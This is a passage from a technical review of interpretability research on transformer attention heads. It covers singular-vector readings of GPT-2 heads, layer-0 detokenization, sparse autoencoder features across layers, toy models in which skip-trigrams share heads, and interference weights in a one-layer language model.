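The researchers also found more readable directions in deeper layers, but they counted them in MLP weights, not attention heads. They judged 960 directions by hand, 40 per layer, and accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top words shared a meaning. They usually rejected lists of loosely associated words. That standard puts early layers at a disadvantage if early attention does broad statistical work, since a head that collects evidence about a passage's topic should produce such lists. They also used GPT-3 as a second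 judge, and it labeled 40–50% of directions readable in the early layers of some GPT-2 models and 80–90% in the late ones.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* applies a different translation to heads and reaches a similar result. Instead of single directions, it uses the whole space that a head can write to, and measures how much of each token's vector lies inside that space:

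$$\left\lVert P\,\frac{e_t - \bar{e}}{\lVert e_t - \bar{e} \rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's unembedding vector, $\bar{e}$ is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, and $P$ projects onto the head's space. The score runs from 0 to 1, and in GPT-2 small a random direction would score about 0.29. A direction the head barely uses counts as much toward the score as its main one.

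In the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, the top tokens often had a theme. Those for head 9.4 were personal pronouns, those for head 8.5 were punctuation marks such as "?" and "!", and those for head 10.6 were largely political words. The team found the top tokens in early layers harder to interpret.

However, the theme of a head's top tokens does not fully show what the head does. The top tokens of induction heads were often numbers, but an induction head copies whatever followed the earlier match, whether or not it is a number. The team also could not tell whether head 10.6 makes political words more likely. They averaged each head's effect on the predictions over ordinary text, but the averages meant little because most passages were unrelated to the head's top tokens.

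Word lists can also miss a simple function. Several heads in the early layers, most clearly head 0.3, attend almost entirely to the current token's own position. This rule is easy to state, but a list of tokens can't show it because it concerns positions.

Tests of such tools may also favour late layers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* evaluates its measure of links between heads partly by how well it recovers 36 heads with known roles in one task, in which the model must choose between two names. Heads that move names dominate the resulting diagram, and these are mainly in late layers. An older measure by Elhage and colleagues, which gives more weight to a head's strongest directions, instead picked out many early heads that nobody had labelled. The test counts these heads as errors, but it can't distinguish errors from early structure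 that researchers haven't named yet.

### Why singular vectors can mix

Even a head with two clear jobs can produce muddled lists. Suppose the two largest parts of a head have the same singular value $\sigma$. Together they contribute $\sigma(u_1v_1^{\top} + u_2v_2^{\top})$. Now rotate both pairs by the same angle $\theta$:

$$u_1' = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2, \qquad u_2' = -\sin\theta\, u_1 + \cos\theta\, u_2$$

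and do the same for $v_1$ and $v_2$. When one multiplies out $u_1'v_1'^{\top} + u_2'v_2'^{\top}$, the cross terms cancel and the original sum returns. The rotated vectors are therefore an equally valid answer. If $u_1$ stands for fire and $u_2$ for weekdays, a rotation by 45 degrees gives one list that mixes words for fire with weekdays and a second that sets the two against each other. The head does exactly what it did before.

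Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained models, but when two values are close, a small change in the weights can mix their vectors almost as thoroughly as a tie would. In the GPT-2 medium heads plotted in the 2022 study, the singular values fell at a fairly steady rate, so near-ties were probably not the main problem there. Mixing could explain the difference between early and late layers only if the values were closer together in early heads.

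Superposition is a second limit. The decomposition returns at most one direction per head dimension, and these directions are all perpendicular. If a head responds to more features than it has dimensions, some of its singular vectors must represent several features or none.

### When singular vectors match features

Several groups have nevertheless found singular vectors that seem to match single features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when we should expect this. They studied the QK circuit, so each pair of singular vectors has one direction for the query and one for the key.

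They began with a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained a head to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Their first theorem explains why. Call the chosen features $x_1$ and $y_1$, and let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be all the features that can occur in query and key tokens. The best QK matrix for the task then has only one nonzero singular value, with singular vectors

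$$u_1 \propto (XX^{\top})^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (YY^{\top})^{-1} y_1$$

If the features are spread evenly across all directions, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ are multiples of the identity matrix and the match is exact. If the features are concentrated in some directions, the singular vectors tilt away from those directions.

The features of real models crowd together. A further theorem guarantees an approximate match between features and singular vectors, but only if the unevenness is below 0.5. Franco and colleagues measured values of 10 to 55 in GPT-2, using the features of sparse autoencoders. For real models the argument therefore rests on a simulation, in which they froze the toy model's features and made them as uneven as GPT-2's. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. That is a close match for a high-dimensional space, but it allows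 an angle of about 40 degrees, which is enough for unrelated words to enter a list.

The match also held for several relations at once. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, each pair got its own singular vectors. But Franco and colleagues gave every pair a different target strength, which kept the singular values distinct and avoided the problem of ties. When a head had more pairs to detect than dimensions, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors and the weakest all shared the last one, so the head could confuse features from different weak pairs.

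In a real model nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. One can split the attention score between a query vector $r$ and a key vector $s$ over the singular vectors:

$$r^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (r^{\top} u_k)(v_k^{\top} s)$$

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should supply nearly all of the score. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so Franco and colleagues tested this on the difference between the score of the token a head attends to and the average score of the other tokens. They used Pythia-160M, which has public snapshots from throughout its training, and studied the heads that earlier work had linked to the task of choosing between two names. By the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account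 for the score difference. This concentration disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so it was not caused by a few singular values being much larger than the rest.

This supports the use of singular vectors, but it also exposes a weakness in the usual practice of translating only a head's top few directions into words. In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so this practice may miss the directions a head uses on a given sentence. The tested heads also already had a known role, so the result doesn't show whether typical early heads are as concentrated, and some of the tested heads were much less concentrated than others.

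Late heads with familiar names can also combine several functions and contain parts that are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave every singular direction in a model an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to stay close to zero wherever possible while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same. When the task was to choose between names, a small share of the directions in the name-mover heads was enough to preserve the predictions. Different directions in one head did different parts of the task, and some directions remained hard to interpret.

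### The first layer in its own vocabulary

If early heads are hard to interpret because we translate their outputs into words, translating their inputs instead should make layer 0 readable. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, without running the model on any text. Detokenization means joining word pieces, such as "Liber" and "tarian", back into meaningful units.

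Like Gibson, they split the input at position $i$ into a token vector and a position vector, both divided by a scale $n_i$ that comes from layer normalisation. Substituting this into the attention score, and dropping whatever softmax would cancel, leaves six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{tok}_i^{\top} W \mathrm{tok}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^{\top} W \mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{tok}_i^{\top} W \mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^{\top} W \mathrm{tok}_j}{n_i n_j} + \frac{b^{\top}\mathrm{tok}_j + b^{\top}\mathrm{pos}_j}{n_j}$$

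Here $W$ is the head's QK circuit and $b$ comes from the query bias. The first term compares two tokens, the second compares two positions, and the next two mix tokens with positions. The last two depend only on the token being read and its position.

The token comparison recovers many word pieces. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the second piece of a word and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as possible partners. For "iens", the top two in head 7 were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". In the same head, " Albert" ranked first for " Einstein" and " North" ranked first for " Korea". A single list of similar words would not show these pairings, because " sap" and "Al" have nothing in common except that "iens" can follow them. This may partly explain why the 2022 researchers reported little success in applying singular vectors to QK circuits.

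Kamoda and colleagues compared heads by measuring how well each head's ranking separates tokens that often come just before a given token from those that don't. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. The table lists their scores beside the roles that Gibson found for the same twelve heads.

| Role according to Gibson | Heads, with their score for recovering adjacent pairs |
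|---|---|
| Attend to nearby tokens, help join word pieces | 7 (0.88), 4 (0.69), 3 (0.63) |
| Average over about 50 tokens | 6 (0.79), 0 (0.73), 10 (0.62), 2 (0.55), 8 (0.44), 9 (0.40) |
| Attend to earlier copies of the current token | 1 (0.40), 5 (0.29) |
| Uncertain | 11 (0.81) |

The two analyses agree on heads 1, 5 and 7, and the score for head 11 suggests a role that Gibson left open. Heads 0 and 6 score well even though content has little effect on where they attend, probably because the score considers only the order in which a head ranks tokens. The weights can therefore show a sensible ranking of partners even when the differences between them are too small to affect where the head attends.

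Joining word pieces also requires a head to attend to nearby tokens, and the position terms make it do so. The term that depends only on the position being read rises steadily towards the current token. The term that compares positions is wave-like but also peaks nearby. The sum of the two predicts head 7's average attention on real text quite well, but it fails for head 1, where the token comparison is much larger and makes the head attend to copies of the current token. In head 7, one of the remaining terms also draws more attention to rare tokens than to common ones, whatever the current token is (the correlation with frequency is −0.68).

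The layer looks obscure through its output but fairly clear through its input, which is good evidence that our tools are biased towards late layers. This is also relevant to the idea that early layers spread one relation over many heads. Heads 4 and 7 both rank " sap" first for "iens", and heads 3 and 7 both rank "Tok" first for "yo". The heads overlap, but each shows the whole relation, so we can recognise it without combining them. The weights don't explain how the layer avoids joining tokens that are already complete words.

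The method works only at layer 0, because the input to later layers no longer splits neatly into a token and a position. Heads just above layer 0 lack this simple input, and their output is still far from the final prediction. The method also depends on position vectors that the model learns and adds at the start, which many newer models don't have.

### Counting features by layer

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output vocabularies, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a layer fits. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, could separate them by including Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different matrix for each. They counted sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads. Each feature has a reading direction, which determines when it becomes active, and a writing direction, which it adds to the residual stream. Liu and Deng translated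 the reading direction through the input vocabulary and the writing direction through the output vocabulary.

A feature counted as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings, their vectors were similar, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. These tests favour features that represent variants of one word, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust". A feature for the end of a rhyming line would fail, so a low count of semantic features doesn't mean that a layer's features are meaningless. A language model that judged the same lists without knowing the results largely agreed with the tests.

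In Llama the two vocabularies gave opposite results. Almost no features in the first layers were semantic when read through the output vocabulary, but the share rose to more than 50% in the last. When features were read through the input vocabulary, the share was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model. A researcher who used only the output vocabulary would wrongly conclude that Llama's early features have no meaning, although most of them stand for tokens the model has just read. This reversal would be expected if the tools favour late layers.

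In Llama, the two curves cross at around layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1% of features are semantic in either vocabulary. The layers that fit neither vocabulary are therefore about a third of the way up, higher than one would expect from the argument based on layer 0 of GPT-2. A token's own vector apparently remains readable for several layers, even after the model has added other information to it.

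Two Gemma-2 models, which have tied embeddings like GPT-2, had high shares of semantic features in the first and last layers and lower shares between them, averaging about 25%. This pattern changed little when Liu and Deng varied the test thresholds. They also removed features one at a time from Gemma-2-9B and Llama. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a semantic feature changed the score of the feature's top output token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. The experiment confirms what features write, but it can't confirm what they read, which is what matters for Llama's early features.

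Early features in Gemma are often readable through the model's vocabulary matrix, while early heads in GPT-2 mostly are not. Both models have a single vocabulary matrix, so the choice of vocabulary can't explain the difference by itself. A likelier reason is that a feature stands for one thing, while a head connects things. One can name "sap" and "iens" without having a name for the rule that links them, and if a head applies the same rule to thousands of pairs, its ten top words will not share a theme. The comparison is loose because the models are different and because training a sparse autoencoder selects for directions that are easy to separate.

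Liu and Deng also multiplied the writing direction of each feature by the query and key weights of the next layer, to see which features attention is set up to use. In Gemma, semantic features generally had weaker links to attention than other features. In the early layers of Llama, this could reverse. At layer 4, for example, the features that recognise tokens had the stronger links. These are potential links between isolated features, and attention on a real sentence also depends on which features occur together. Still, they suggest that nameable features largely determine where early heads in Llama attend, even if what the heads then write cannot be named using the output vocabulary.

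## Toy models in which several relations share the same heads

Anyone who translates a head's weights into words assumes that the head makes sense by itself. If several heads divide a relation among them, an accurate translation of one head may still mislead. Researchers can't easily check whether heads do this in a large model because they don't know which relations it has learned, so they have trained toy models on artificial tasks where they choose the relations.

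### Why one head confuses two phrases

The toy models grew out of the "keep in bay" error that Elhage and colleagues described. The correct phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", are skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token A and the current token B together make token C more likely to come next.

Let $a_B$ be the attention that the current token B gives to "keep", and let $o_C$ be how much the OV circuit raises the score of C when the head attends to "keep". The head adds $a_B\, o_C$ to the score of C. Suppose "in" and "at" both give "keep" all their attention, and the OV circuit raises "mind" and "bay" by 3 each.

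| Text so far | Ideal effect on "mind" | Ideal effect on "bay" | Actual effect on "mind" | Actual effect on "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| keep … at | 0 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Choosing other numbers doesn't solve the problem. The product of the two correct effects, $(a_{\text{in}}\, o_{\text{mind}})(a_{\text{at}}\, o_{\text{bay}})$, contains the same four factors as the product of the two wrong ones, so if the head raises both correct phrases, it must also raise both wrong ones. An increase of 3 makes a token about 20 times more likely relative to tokens the head doesn't affect, and the wrong phrase "keep in bay" gets the same boost.

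Elhage and colleagues thought the head is probably still worth having, because the model gains more from the correct phrases than it loses from the wrong ones. They did not measure the loss. They also expected other parts of a larger model to hide some of these errors, but not all, and did not test this.

### Anthropic's toy model and its correction

A model with more than one head can avoid the error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, calls skip-trigrams OV-incoherent if different current tokens attend to the same earlier token but need different outputs, as "in" and "at" do after "keep". The team trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which a few chosen skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When the data contained more OV-incoherent skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each skip-trigram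 over at least two heads. The team described this as superposition across attention heads and warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a simpler explanation. Two heads can handle a large number of skip-trigrams that begin with the same token, and they can do so without any error. Applied to the example above, the method works like this:

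| Text so far | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | "mind" +3 | attends to "keep", writes nothing | "mind" +3 |
| keep … at | "bay" +3 | attends to "keep", writes nothing | "bay" +3 |
| "in", no "keep" | "mind" +3 | "mind" −3 | 0 |
| "at", no "keep" | "bay" +3 | "bay" −3 | 0 |

Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the word that would complete its phrase. Head 1 attends to "keep" if it is present, and otherwise attends to the current token and cancels what head 0 wrote. Adding "keep … under wraps" takes only one more entry in each head.

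The method depends on softmax, which means that more attention to one token leaves less for the others. "Keep" contributes nothing to the output directly, but it draws head 1's attention away from the current token and so stops the cancellation. A list of skip-trigrams can't describe this because it treats every earlier token separately. Counting skip-trigrams therefore overstates how many different things the layer has to do, and having more skip-trigrams than heads does not prove superposition. Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of its example.

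Even after the correction, looking at a single head can still mislead. Someone who read only head 1 would conclude that "in" makes "mind" less likely, although the two heads together make it more likely after "keep". The heads in trained models also divided the skip-trigrams between them instead of taking one role each, as in the table. A relation can therefore be spread across heads, and hard to recognise in any of them, even when the layer has enough heads for its task.

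### Two heads that identify a pair of tokens

Other researchers then built a toy model with the opposite difficulty, which they called OV-coherent. The current token is always the same, but the correct output depends on two earlier tokens, so what a head should copy from one of them depends on the other. Of the twelve tokens in the input vocabulary, token 0 marks where the model must answer, tokens 1 to 4 are signals and the rest are noise. Each sequence contains two signal tokens, possibly the same one twice, which gives ten possible pairs. The model must identify the pair when it reaches token 0.

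A model with one attention layer, two heads of five dimensions each and no MLP solved this task perfectly. Each head followed a strict order of priority. One attended to token 2 if present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order, so together the heads always covered both signals. The order also let each head exclude some pairs. For example, if the first head attends to 3, the text can't contain a 2, so the head doesn't need to raise the score of the pair (2, 3).

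When the signals are 3 and 4, the heads do roughly the following:

| Order of preference | Attends to | Pairs it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 4) |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 4) |

Only the correct pair, (3, 4), gets support from both heads. Each head alone leaves three candidates, so combining the heads lowers the loss.

However, one head could have done the whole task. It could attend equally to both signals and let each signal raise the score of every pair that contains it. If the signals were 3 and 4, the pair (3, 4) would receive two contributions, while (1, 3) would receive only one. Each signal would also have to raise its own double, such as (3, 3), slightly more than its other pairs, so that the double wins when the signal occurs twice. This solution needs a head with at least four dimensions to keep the four signals apart, and the trained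 heads had five. Training therefore produced a shared solution even though a lack of heads did not require one.

The argument that sharing is necessary is stronger when each head has only one dimension, which is too few for the simple one-head solution. Two such heads still solved the task perfectly, but they spread their attention in a way the researchers found much harder to follow. One of the model's creators later accepted that neither interference between heads nor a relation distributed across heads is enough to establish superposition. Having too few dimensions can also cause relations to mix inside one head, as in Franco and colleagues' toy model.

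### When sharing heads pays

A clearer case of attention superposition comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). This toy model has five attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern $A_k$ and OV circuit $O_k$, but only two heads. For each behaviour the model learns a pair of numbers, $m_k$, that determine how much of its pattern and of its OV circuit go into each head. Multiplying this out gives the layer's output before a final step that sets negative values to zero:

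$$\sum_k \lVert m_k \rVert^2\, A_k O_k \;+\; \sum_{k \neq l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A_k O_l$$

Here $A_k O_l$ means attending where behaviour $k$ attends and copying what behaviour $l$ copies. The first sum contains the five behaviours that the model should reproduce. The second contains errors of the "keep in bay" kind. It vanishes only if all the vectors $m_k$ are perpendicular to each other, which is impossible for five vectors in two dimensions. If they were evenly spaced, the dot product would be 0.31 for neighbouring vectors and −0.81 for the others.

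The trained vectors formed a pattern much like that of features in earlier toy models of superposition. Representing all five behaviours with some interference presumably gave a lower loss than leaving three of them out. The pattern tended to appear only when the OV circuits were sparse, which makes sense because a behaviour that writes to few dimensions rarely interferes with the others.

This model is less realistic than the skip-trigram models in one important respect. It is given the five attention patterns and can add or subtract them freely, whereas a real head must produce positive weights that sum to one. The evidence that Jermyn and colleagues found in a real model depends on the same simplification, because their trained replacement also combines patterns linearly.

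Sharing also appears with ordinary softmax attention. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention layer to do linear regression from 40 examples in its input. For one regression problem, the layer learned positive heads, which give more weight to examples that resemble the new case, and negative heads, which give more weight to those that don't. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the overall mean and leaves the trend. With two regression problems and at least four heads, each problem got its own positive and negative heads. With three heads, one head acted as the positive head for one problem and the negative head for the other, although the solution varied between training runs. Testing this shared head on only one problem would miss its role in the other.

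### How many relations a layer can hold

Layers might also divide their work among heads to reduce interference. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) calculates how large a layer's queries and keys must be to store a given number of relations. In the simplest case, each of $m$ items must attend to exactly one partner. The items' vectors have $d$ dimensions, with $d$ much smaller than $m$, so the vectors overlap.

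Consider a head with $d_k$ query-key dimensions that handles $B$ of these relations. In Adler's construction, the score for a correct partner grows in proportion to $d_k$, while the noise from overlapping vectors is roughly

$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

To keep the noise below the signal, $d_k$ must be at least proportional to $(B/d)^2 \log m$. A single head that handles all $m$ relations has $B = m$, so it needs about $(m/d)^2 \log m$ dimensions. Splitting the relations among $m/d$ heads, with $d$ relations each, reduces this to about $\log m$ dimensions per head, or $(m/d)\log m$ in total. With eight times as many items as dimensions, a single head would need about eight times as many dimensions as the smaller heads combined. Adler shows this for one way of building a head and doesn't rule out a better single-head design.

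In experiments with 64 to 512 items, the smallest budget that worked was close to $1.19\, m \log m / d$, and the median head width at that budget was 11 dimensions. Several narrow heads often succeeded where one head failed. This advantage persisted with softmax and in a one-layer transformer block that used GPT-2's token vectors.

These results predict polysemantic heads, but not necessarily distributed relations. Adler's construction assigns each relation to one head, which also has to store many unrelated relations. Adler suggests that models might also store important relations in several heads to reduce noise. That could explain why heads 4 and 7 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small both rank " sap" first as a partner for "iens". Such copies would make the layer redundant, but each head would still be readable.

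### A gated attention block as a remedy

If a layer spreads its relations over several heads, one could train a replacement that separates them. The gated attention block does this for OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. It was trained to reproduce the original attention block's outputs, and it has twice as many heads, each with a gate for every pair of tokens.

The block computes a gate by multiplying one number derived from the current token by one derived from the earlier token, then limiting the result to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the head's attention weight by the gate. A penalty during training discourages more than one head from having an open gate for the same pair of tokens. It raises each gate value to the power 0.6 before summing, so one fully open gate contributes 1, while two half-open gates contribute about 1.32.

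In the main example, a four-head model had learned five skip-trigrams that all began with the same token. Four of these were each carried by a single head, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head gated block, each skip-trigram had a head that was sufficient for it, so the block still ranked the correct token first when the researchers removed any combination of the other heads. They got the same result on the other toy models they tried, including some whose weights they had set by hand to spread a skip-trigram over two heads.

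The gated block was not tested on a language model. It also wasn't compared systematically with a block that had extra heads but no penalty, so the extra heads may account for some of the improvement. The penalty applies only when several heads read the same pair of tokens, so it is poorly suited to the OV-coherent model, where the two heads usually read different tokens. A clean gated block shows that the relations can be separated, but not how the original heads computed them, because the block learns to match outputs and may reach them by a different method.

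### Exact answers from uninformative attention patterns

Even a complete record of a layer's attention patterns may not reveal its algorithm. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for a small artificial language of balanced brackets of several types, where "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. To know which closing bracket may come next, a model must identify the most recent bracket still open. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket.

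Wen and colleagues studied transformers with two layers, in which the first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They asked which attention patterns in the second layer allow the best possible predictions for strings of any length. Let $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ be the first layer's vectors for a matching pair of brackets, and let $x$ and $x'$ be its vectors for any two closing brackets that could be the current token. Under mild conditions, the second layer must satisfy

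$$(x - x')^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, (e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}}) = 0$$

The difference in score between an opening bracket and its partner must not depend on which closing bracket is the current token. The proof works by inserting many complete pairs into a string. These pairs don't change which bracket is still open, so they should not change the prediction. If their contributions to the layer's output did not cancel, enough of them would outweigh the information about the open bracket.

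The condition is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are distinct enough and the MLP after the attention layer is powerful enough. It allows many different attention patterns, and Wen and colleagues conclude that a layer's pattern can be "nearly randomized" without harming the model. It even allows uniform attention, because when $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is zero, every score is zero and the equation holds automatically.

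Uniform attention can solve the task because matching brackets can have opposite value vectors. In "([]", suppose the value vectors are $v$ for "(", $w$ for "[" and $-w$ for "]". The inner pair cancels, so the average is $v/3$. Layer normalisation removes the effect of dividing by the length, and the MLP can detect that "(" is still open. If several brackets are open, their vectors also encode depth, so the MLP can find the innermost one.

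Two-layer models that Wen and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention patterns also differed widely and typically did not single out the last open bracket. Encouraging the models to satisfy the balance condition improved their predictions on strings longer than those in training.

The theorem limits only what one can learn from one part of a model. Someone who also examined the value vectors and the MLP could discover how the brackets cancel. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research that traces complete circuits.

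The bracket model's second layer computes a plain average, as the six broad heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small nearly do, and the model uses that average to parse brackets exactly. This also complicates the idea that early attention is diffuse because it does broad statistical work, since later parts of a model may use a head's average for something precise.

### From toy models to early layers

The toy models make it plausible that relations share heads in real language models, but most have only one attention layer, so they can't show that sharing is more common in early layers than in late ones. Sharing may well occur above the first layer. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence of this in the second layer of a small model, where average attention to the correct token never rose much above 0.8.

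Toy models in which relations share heads can explain why early heads are harder to interpret only if we also assume that early layers carry out more attention behaviours per head, or that training divides those behaviours among heads more often in those layers. Capacity alone can't explain the difference, because every layer of a model like GPT-2 small has the same number of heads and the same dimensions.

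Early layers could share heads among relations either more or less than later layers do. They must join word pieces, find repeated tokens and collect recent context at almost every position, so they may have to handle many relations at once. But superposition works best when the relations sharing heads rarely occur together. If early relations are constantly active, sharing heads would cause more interference, and training should favour it less. Later layers may handle a larger number of rare relations, which would suit superposition better.

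None of these toy-model studies measures how many relations each layer of a real model handles. Adler argues that nobody can observe this number directly, because heads do different things in different contexts and many relations overlap in the same dimensions. Counting the heads that have several jobs doesn't give this number either, since a head can have several jobs without sharing any of them with other heads. In real models, He, Wang and colleagues found learned attention units spread over several heads. They also ask why induction mostly stays within single heads while other behaviours do not.

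A more practical test would replace each layer of one model twice, once with units that may use several heads and once with units tied to one head. If sharing explains why early heads are hard to interpret, tying units to single heads should reduce performance most in the early layers. The analyses of GPT-2 small's layer 0 give some reason to doubt this prediction, because they recovered pairs of word pieces and averages of recent words from individual heads.

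## Unwanted connections between features in a one-layer language model

Overlap between features creates connections that serve no purpose, which can make an attention layer hard to interpret even if no two relations share a head. Researchers at Anthropic measured how common these connections are in a small language model and how much they affect its predictions.

### How overlap changes attention scores

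Take again three features in a plane, with directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose a head should attend from tokens with feature 1 to earlier tokens that also have feature 1. The simplest QK circuit for this is $w_1 w_1^{\top}$, which gives a query token $x$ and a key token $y$ the score

$$(x \cdot w_1)(w_1 \cdot y)$$

When the query and key tokens both have feature 1, their attention score is 1 × 1 = 1. But when the query token has feature 2 and the key token has feature 3, the score is (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.25, even though the two features are unrelated.

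Two negative readings produce a positive score in an attention head. Setting negative readings to zero would prevent this, but a head has no such step. Shi and colleagues show how much the lack of this step limits a linear reader in the simplest case, where two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a reader that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

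The same calculation works with more features and dimensions. Suppose $n$ features with random directions are active at each token, in a residual stream of $d$ dimensions. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. Adding $n$ of these gives an error of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, because the errors partly cancel. The query and the key each contribute an error of this size, so the noise in the score is about

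$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} = \frac{n}{d}$$

With 256 dimensions, the usual noise is 0.04 for 10 active features and 0.20 for 50, compared with a score of 1 for a genuine match. Softmax also compares many tokens at once, and among 1,000 earlier tokens the largest accidental score would typically be about three times the usual noise, or roughly 0.6 with 50 active features. Adler argues that the OV circuit can't reliably correct a mistaken match, since it can only pass on what the QK circuit has selected.

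These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they assume random directions, which real features don't have. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. With only 200 dimensions, the networks gave words with related meanings similar directions. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" was useful because each word is evidence for the other. This clustering weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. The random-direction estimate may therefore exaggerate the harm from overlap. It may also understate how much related features overlap, so a head that matches "December" could respond to "January" as well.

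### A toy model with known connections

Useful connections are easier to tell from accidental ones in a model where the useful ones are known. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) began with a network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Only the connection from each feature to itself is useful. They trained the network twice from different random starting points and compared the virtual weights, which are the direct connections between features found by multiplying the weight matrices together. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the remaining weights were unrelated between the two runs.

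In that network, one could find most of the useful weights by picking out the large ones. Earlier work at Anthropic suggested that this fails in language models. One feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had sensible and senseless connections of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its task required roughly 200 of the 16,384 possible connections. After training, the useful and accidental weights overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them.

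Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of an interference weight. The first is based on how a virtual weight differs from the weight the model would have if it did not have to compress its features. The second is based on whether removing the weight makes the model's predictions worse. The first is hard to apply when one weight is useful for several features. For example, if two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, one weight can double both.

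Removing weights one at a time is too slow for large models, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues tried four faster measures on the toy model: the weight's size, its average effect, its average effect weighted toward cases where the target is strongly active, and how often its two features are active together. These looked more promising for finding the weights that most improve predictions than for finding every useful weight. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

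In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder toy model and trained a ranking of its virtual weights, so that keeping only the top-ranked weights would do as little damage as possible. Their method found the useful weights much better than the four easily computed measures did. Keeping only the top-ranked weights even gave better predictions than keeping all of them, so the remaining weights were harmful taken together. However, Arora and colleagues had to freeze the matrix that compresses the features to reproduce the original model's behaviour reliably, which departs from the original description.

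### A language model written out as virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window holds up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers left out layer normalisation, so each direct path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. They added a separate correction for the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model made the same predictions as the original.

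Multiplying out the matrices gives about 331 million virtual weights in six families. Each token and each position counts as a separate input, which makes 5,120 inputs in all.

| Family | What one weight measures | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to prediction | Direct effect of the current token or position on the score of a possible next token | 21 |
| Feature to prediction | Effect of an MLP feature on that score | 17 |
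| Input to feature | Direct effect of the current token or position on an MLP feature | 21 |
| Query–key | Effect of a pair of inputs on one head's attention score | 105 |
| Attention to prediction | Effect on a next-token score when one head attends to an input | 84 |
| Attention to feature | Effect on an MLP feature when one head attends to an input | 84 |

Attention accounts for more than four fifths of these weights, partly because each head needs its own tables, while the two kinds of direct path need only one table each.

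### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers gave each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

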